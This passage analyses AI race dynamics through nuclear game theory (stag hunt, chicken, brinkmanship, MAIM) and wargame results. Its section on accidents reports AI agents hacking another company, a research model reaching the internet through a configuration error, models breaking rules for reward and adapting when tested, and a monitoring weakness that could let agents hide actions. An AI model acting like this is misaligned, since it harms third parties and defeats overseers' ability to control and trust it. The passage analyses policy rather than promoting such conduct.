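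The 50 percent figure also rests on a hidden assumption that doom is less bad than winning is good, since the limit, W/(W + C), exceeds one half only if C is smaller than W. Ash's worry about secrecy is stronger, because in a stag hunt mistrust alone can end an agreement that both sides would like to keep.

According to a post responding to Ash, AI resembles nuclear weapons more than he thinks, but only if it is compared to the right part of the nuclear story. Building the weapons can be a prisoner's dilemma. In the post's example, a country gives up 1 to build them and takes 2 from a rival that has none, so both countries build and both end up at −1. Launching them can be a stag hunt. If a first strike weakens the enemy's retaliation without preventing it, each side prefers to hold fire as long as the other does, but would rather shoot first if war is coming. If nothing can weaken retaliation,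 holding fire is best whatever the other side does.

The *crises* that Schelling and Powell described are a third part of nuclear history. The Cuban crisis was a dispute between countries that already had nuclear weapons and did not want to launch them, and it is usually modeled as a game of chicken. The four combinations of risk show that an AI race could resemble any of the three parts, so calling it a new nuclear arms race doesn't settle whether threats, treaties or self-interest alone would restrain it.

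### What scholars accept and reject in the nuclear analogy

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Scholars mostly agree that both technologies came from scientific breakthroughs, have peaceful and military uses, matter greatly to the balance of power, and could cause global harm. They also tend to agree that competition over AI as a whole is not an arms race, because AI has uses throughout the economy, though there may be one in military AI.

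The differences they stress are mainly about how hard AI would be to govern. AI is software and develops quickly, private companies build most of it, and inspectors would struggle to monitor it. There is also no shared view of its dangers like the one that followed the bombing of Hiroshima. None of the similarities or differences is directly about what happens to the danger when one side backs down, yet several of them bear on it:

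- A government can back down while companies in other countries, or even its own, carry on, so p₁ may stay high.
- It is hard to see whether a software project has stopped. Some scholars therefore suggest monitoring the specialised chips that large AI systems need, much as inspectors track uranium, although chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive.
- A developer that has published its model's weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned, cannot take them back. Withdrawing a model is not like withdrawing missiles from Cuba.

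Hatz argues that the nuclear analogy can be useful even when the technologies differ a great deal. Nuclear history provides concepts for thinking about strategy, examples of policies that failed, and precedents for ambitious proposals that might otherwise seem naive. The examples and precedents remain useful because they don't require the two cases to work alike. Borrowing the concepts is riskier. Hatz writes that they still work when specific conditions differ, but a government that took the advice to look determined from a nuclear crisis and applied it to a race in which a second racer adds little danger would encourage its rival to speed up.

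One failure was the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have given an international body control of dangerous nuclear activities. According to one work in the review, the Soviet Union rejected it because it saw the plan as a way to make American dominance permanent. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came more than twenty years later, once each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the weapons from other countries. According to the same work, a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability would look like and why restraint would benefit them. In a stag hunt, restraint benefits both sides as soon as they both believe that p₁ is above the limit, but a state that is behind may suspect that the leader exaggerates the danger to protect its lead.

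## Whether AI rivals use danger to influence each other

Of the four combinations of risk, only the game of chicken gives a side a reason to yield when its rival looks determined. A side can still try to frighten its rival in the other three. Nixon tried to look mad without success, and a company or a government could misjudge an AI race in the same way. An act counts as Schelling's kind of threat if one side deliberately creates a shared danger that it does not fully control, and the rival can see the danger, knows what would end it and trusts that complying will end it.

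### Accidents as warnings

In July 2026, AI agents at the American company OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. An agent is an AI system that works through a long task by itself. In September, one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models.

The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training on October 1. By then the company had barred internet access and had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, that could let attackers run code on other people's systems. OpenAI has also informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by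 its agents.

In one respect these incidents fit Schelling's idea better than anything Kennedy did, because OpenAI lacked full control over the danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the Hugging Face incident as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules to get reward, the score used to train them. But OpenAI did not mean to endanger anyone and made no demand, and a rival could not have ended the danger by slowing down. The danger was a by-product risk if competition made OpenAI's engineers less careful, and otherwise an ordinary accident.

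An accident can still influence rivals without anyone intending it to. Some people expect a limited AI disaster to be a "Chernobyl moment" that shocks governments and companies into cooperating. Tan calls such an event a warning shot. His examples are a trading system that sets off a financial crash after being told to maximise returns, a program balancing the electricity grid that cuts off hospitals, and a small group that uses a freely available model to make a new pathogen. He predicts that none of these would stop a race by itself. They might convince both sides that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, but that would not change their choice because of the cancellation effect.

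People usually learn more from an accident about how likely a catastrophe is than about how bad it would be, and likelihood doesn't cancel out completely. The next table uses Tan's formulas with a prize of 4, an investment of 1, C = 20 and a payoff of 0 for the follower.

| Chance that deployment is safe | Payoff from leading | Payoff from following |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | −1.8 | −4 |
| 40% | −11.4 | −12 |
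| 25% | −15 | −15 |
| 20% | −16.2 | −16 |

If an accident convinces both sides that deployment has only a 40 percent chance of being safe, the advantage of going first shrinks from 2.2 to 0.6. It disappears if they put that chance below 25 percent. So a warning could stop the race even in Tan's model, but it would have to be extremely alarming, because at 26 percent both sides would still deploy, with nearly a three-in-four chance of catastrophe.

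Accidents may also change what developers think of each other. Suppose two developers each start with an 80 percent chance of deploying safely, and after an accident at one of them, both lower their estimate of its chance to 70 percent. The developer that had the accident now expects to lose 4.2 by leading and 4 by following, so it prefers to follow. Its rival becomes keener to lead, because it now expects to lose 6 by following instead of 4. The first developer would leave the race, but only if it accepted that it was less safe than its rival. It might instead decide that it had fixed the problem and was now the safer of the two. Tan expects a warning shot to speed up the race when each side believes itself safer. He also cites the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, who find that a greater risk of extinction makes people more impatient and so less willing to invest in reducing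 it.

Nobody left the race in the cases described here. OpenAI's September pause lasted less than a month, and Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model by about six weeks. Unlike Khrushchev, who gave up his missiles, neither company gave up what it was racing for. Tan predicts this, but his model doesn't include pauses, because each side in it either deploys or lets its rival deploy. Under Tan's assumptions, a company that stops to repair its defences and then starts again makes its later deployment less dangerous, because it has spent time on safety.

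It is hard to tell how much safeguards reduce the danger. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, said in October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, one of which could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes. Rendall and colleagues say the most advanced systems can often tell when they are being tested, and sometimes adapt their behaviour. A dangerous weakness inside a laboratory may therefore put no pressure on rivals, because they do not know about it, just as Kennedy did not know about the Soviet submarine's nuclear torpedo.

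Tan accepts that a warning shot could work indirectly, by leading governments to change the payoffs, for example by adopting his proposals for sharing the prize or requiring collateral. In the example with a prize of 4, a forfeit of just over 2.2 is enough to remove the advantage of deploying first, even though each side would lose 20 in a catastrophe. With a prize of 8, the forfeit has to be 5.4. Tan warns that a developer who expects total dominance may be willing to lose the collateral, so a rule that works for a modest prize could fail when the stakes are highest. The pauses of 2026 did not change these payoffs, because each company bore the losses from its own delay and kept the whole prize.

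### Restraint as a signal

A company that pauses in public might be trying to influence its rivals by reassuring them. In a stag hunt, reassurance could be enough to make them wait. In the version of Tan's game where both sides can wait, a state waits if it thinks the chance that its rival will deploy is below 62 percent. A pause that lowered a state's estimate from 70 to 50 percent would therefore make it wait.

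A pause is weaker evidence that a developer would hold back if others did when less cooperative developers would also have paused in the same position. Suppose a developer is equally likely to be cooperative, meaning that it would hold back if others did, or determined to win whatever others do. Suppose also that every cooperative developer pauses after a security failure. If 80 percent of determined developers would pause too, because they need to repair the damage anyway, a pause raises the probability that the developer is cooperative from 50 percent to only 56 percent. If only 20 percent of determined developers would pause, the probability rises to 83 percent.

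OpenAI's pause in September seems to be weak evidence of whether the company would hold back to preserve an agreement. A research model had just reached the internet, and even a company with no interest in cooperation would have wanted to know how. OpenAI also tied the restart to its own defences, not to anything its rivals did. The pause does show that the company was willing to lose some time to regain control of its systems, which matters for safety.

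The motive for Anthropic's delay is harder to interpret. Amodei stressed in public how much six weeks matter in this race, as he might if he wanted rivals to notice the sacrifice, and he also called for guardrails. But the company gave safety and security as its reasons, and a company worried about its own security would have reason to delay whatever its rivals did. A developer that is short of computing power or behind schedule could also present an unavoidable delay as a generous one. The public record doesn't rule out any of these motives, and more than one may apply.

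None of this is a threat. If Anthropic's delay had any effect on the danger, it lowered the danger for a while, and a rival that ignored the delay would have faced no punishment. A pause can be part of brinkmanship only if the company threatens to resume, less carefully, unless its rivals stop too. For the threat to work, a rival that believed it would have to find the resulting danger worse than stopping. In most of the games considered so far, the rival would race instead.

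### Refusing to slow down

Other leaders have said publicly that they will not slow down. Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump, the American president, as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and that the United States leads China and everybody else and will continue to do so. They also quote Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, who in August 2026 stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.

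These statements resemble throwing away the steering wheel in a game of chicken, except that the speakers can still change course. A president who refuses to slow down can change his mind next month, and a company can change its plans even faster. The commission's programme would make it harder for a government to reverse course, because it would create budgets and give officials and contractors an interest in continuing. Even then, a commitment to build AGI would put Schelling's kind of pressure on a rival only if the rival were better off stopping once it believed the commitment.

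The statements also contain no demand. Khrushchev knew exactly what Kennedy wanted him to remove, while Trump's slogan contains no request to China. Zuckerberg does mention slowing rivals, but keeping resources from a rival can slow it whether or not it is afraid. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly describe racing to AGI as a policy in which a government avoids anything that might slow its own development and tries to slow its competitors. Unlike a threat, this policy doesn't depend on the rival choosing to comply.

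Talk of an AI race may be aimed at a domestic audience. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, OpenAI argued against certain rules, such as those on the use of copyrighted material, by saying they would hurt America's chances in the race against China. A company that wants lighter regulation has a reason to describe the race as urgent whether or not it fears losing. But Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, have both said that a more democratic world depends on democracies reaching AGI before authoritarian states do, which sounds like real fear that a rival will win. Executives could make the same statements out of fear, to lobby their own government, or to send a message to Beijing. Private messages between governments might settle the question, as Soviet archives did for parts of the Cuban missile crisis, but outsiders don't have them.

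If Trump is directing his claim to be ahead at China, he is more plausibly trying to discourage China than to intimidate it. A rival that believes it cannot catch up has little to gain by racing, however safe or dangerous the race is. But a boast can also alarm a government into trying harder, as Emery-Xu and colleagues think Khrushchev's did in the missile race.

Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If they are right, threats cannot make China back down, because it isn't racing. Announcing a race might persuade China to start racing. If the situation is a stag hunt, where each side prefers to cooperate as long as the other does, that would destroy an agreement both sides would have kept.

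### Threats against a rival's project

A state can deliberately use danger to influence a rival by threatening to sabotage its AI project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutually assured destruction. States can already threaten a rival's project, for example with cyberattacks, so a government that expects sabotage may decide against a project that others would find threatening. The paper presents MAIM as a form of deterrence that may soon exist, not as a call to attack, much as Cold War analysts could describe mutual destruction without wanting a nuclear war. Unlike with an accident or a boast, the rival can learn which project to stop, and stopping it removes the reason for the attack.

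When a state threatens to sabotage a rival's AI project, the shared danger is war, not an AI accident. Successful sabotage would stop a risky project, at least for a time, but the victim might retaliate, and neither side could be sure how far the fighting would go. As in Schelling's account, the threatener only has to accept a chance of war. If war is ten times as bad as losing the race (L = 1, C = 10), a state that would otherwise lose should be willing to run a 10 percent risk of war for sabotage that is certain to work, and about 5 percent for sabotage that works half the time. A government that thinks a rival's dominance is half as bad as nuclear war would accept up to 50 percent if the sabotage were certain to work. A rival could still use salami tactics against the threat, since each new AI model may be only a little more capable than the last.

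### How an AI race could lead to war

A state might also attack without threatening first. Rendall and colleagues point out that states have historically resorted to preventive war when they feared a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage, but they give several reasons to doubt that this will happen over AI. Superintelligence is still only a theoretical possibility, and leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not be enough to end a rival's programme. The two leading countries in AI, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over work that looks harmless from the outside. They add that the same complacency may lead governments to underestimate the risk of losing control of AI.

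They nevertheless think a state might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, as the United States did over Cuba. This would be more likely if the rival's systems were clearly improving themselves at an accelerating pace (an intelligence explosion). The comparison with Cuba is useful but loose, because American planes photographed the missile sites and Kennedy could show the pictures to other governments. Nobody can photograph an algorithm, so a state that attacked because of secret intelligence about one would have trouble convincing others, or even its own officials, that the danger was real.

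Other paths to war need no decision to stop a rival's project. Rendall and colleagues discuss several:

- A race speeds up the automation of warfare, which leaves leaders less time in a crisis. Several governments have given assurances about keeping decisions on nuclear weapons in human hands, but a weaker state that is losing ground may be tempted to automate them. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating launch decisions. An enemy might also trick an AI system into a mistake.
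- Governments cannot count AI as they count planes or missiles, so they may disagree about who is stronger. One side may enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack has already crippled its defences. Each could go to war thinking it has a good chance of winning.
- A state that fears for its nuclear deterrent may be quick to shoot in a crisis, even if the fear is unjustified. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could easily defeat the countermeasures that would protect submarines and missiles.
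- Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, and its status is already a source of tension between the United States and China. Competition over AI would make a crisis there more likely to turn into war.

In each of these cases, competition raises the danger of war but nobody uses that danger to win concessions, so it is a by-product risk like the danger of an AI accident. Schelling's reasoning would become relevant only once a crisis had begun. Two governments in a standoff over Taiwan could try to outlast each other as Kennedy and Khrushchev did, and an AI race in the background would raise what both stand to lose by conceding. With W = 1 and C = 10, raising L from 1 to 3 increases a side's critical risk from 18 to 36 percent. Such a crisis could be more dangerous than either the race or the dispute alone.

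Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that preventive war is most plausible when a state cannot credibly promise not to use AGI to dominate its rivals. This reverses the usual problem of assurance. In the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy had to convince Khrushchev that the United States would not attack if he withdrew the missiles. In an AI race, the leading side has to convince its rival, while the rival can still fight, that losing will be bearable.

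### What players did in a simulated race

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports what happened when people acted out an AI race in a game called Intelligence Rising. Two teams usually play the US and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn represents two years. In each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort among projects, without knowing what the others have chosen. Teams may keep their choices secret. A facilitator decides the results, taking into account each team's military, cyber and diplomatic strength.

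In the game, research advances through four levels. At the last, a team can deploy "radically transformative AI", which the designers expect to change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. A dice roll then helps determine whether the system is safe. The paper covers 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024, most with 8 to 12 players. A game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI*.

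Several teams often reach the final technology on the last turn. Each then rolls separately for safety, and one unsafe system ruins the outcome for everyone. The teams' risks are therefore independent under these rules, and a team cannot frighten a rival into stopping by neglecting its own safety research.

Companies almost always raced each other when research was public. They told governments that safety was important, but those pursuing the final technology either ignored safety until the end or tried to get governments to pay for it. In almost every game the facilitator offered the deploying team the choice to delay, and no team delayed because of safety concerns. The players had heard of the danger. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked on AI or AI governance or were training to do so, and five took place at conferences of the effective altruism community, where many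 people work on AI risk.

The rules of the game probably explain part of this result. The game has victory conditions and ends after the last turn, so a team that waits has no later chance to deploy. In some games, a pause before the last level gave teams time to check that their systems were safe, and these games often avoided catastrophe. Gruetzemacher and colleagues admit that such caution is perhaps less realistic. Teams willing to pause may also have been more cooperative in other ways, which may explain part of the better outcomes.

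Players were much more willing to stop someone else. In quite a few games the runner-up, usually a government allied with its own country's companies, attacked to prevent the leader from deploying. Some launched cyberattacks to halt the leader's research or steal the technology, others used armies, and in a few games players used nuclear weapons. In about a third of the most recent games, competition for computing power led China to invade Taiwan and take over its chip factories. Fighting never improved the outcome. It destroyed data centres, killed people, set back safety research, and gave the survivors a strong reason to rush.

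These attacks resemble the sabotage in *Superintelligence Strategy*, but either deterrence failed or nobody attempted it. The paper on the games describes teams that found out about a rival's project and struck. It does not report how often a team first told the rival to stop and threatened consequences if it didn't. After each game, facilitators could fill in a form on how prominent various themes had been. One theme was "military actions or threats", which combines the two things that a student of brinkmanship needs to separate. Facilitators filled in the form for only 17 of the 43 games.

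Secrecy may help explain why players struck without warning. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that building up cyber power could be more destabilising than building up military power, possibly because cyber weapons, unlike armies, are not visible. A team that hides its ability to sabotage a project can use it more effectively, but cannot deter anyone with it. Teams also hid their research. In one of the paper's examples, a company signs a treaty promising to pause advanced research until all the safety work is finished, but continues the research in secret.

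Agreements to slow down or develop the technology jointly were rare. When players reached one, the facilitator asked each party privately whether it would comply, and usually at least one team with substantial research capacity defected. When the American presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the new president's policies usually disrupted earlier agreements, though the facilitators found that even American players were bad at switching from playing one party to playing the other. Gruetzemacher told Axios that race conditions in general are very sensitive to changes of power in the United States.

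The games are better for suggesting what could happen than for estimating how likely it is. The three facilitators designed the game, ran it, judged the results of players' actions and wrote the paper, and they acknowledge that they may have pushed the stories in particular directions. Players were mostly young, educated and affluent people from Europe and North America, and many of them found it easier to play Western leaders than Chinese ones. The finding that China tended to take safety at least as seriously as the United States may therefore reflect who the players were more than how China would act.

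Running the game for years made its facilitators more worried that a race would lead directly to war, and more willing to accept a Chinese victory if an agreement protected the independence of Western states. They now consider such guarantees, for democracies and other governments alike, critical to success when one AI system becomes dominant. A runner-up that expects to keep its government and its values has less reason to attack in the final turns.

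Such a guarantee would be harder to believe than Kennedy's promise not to invade Cuba, because Khrushchev would still have had nuclear weapons if Kennedy had broken his word. Gruetzemacher and colleagues ask what would stop the winner of an AI race from breaking its promise once it had the technology. They tentatively suggest building technical limits into the AI systems and letting the other side check that they are there. Rivals would have to cooperate to an unprecedented degree on their most sensitive national-security technology, and start while each still hoped to win.
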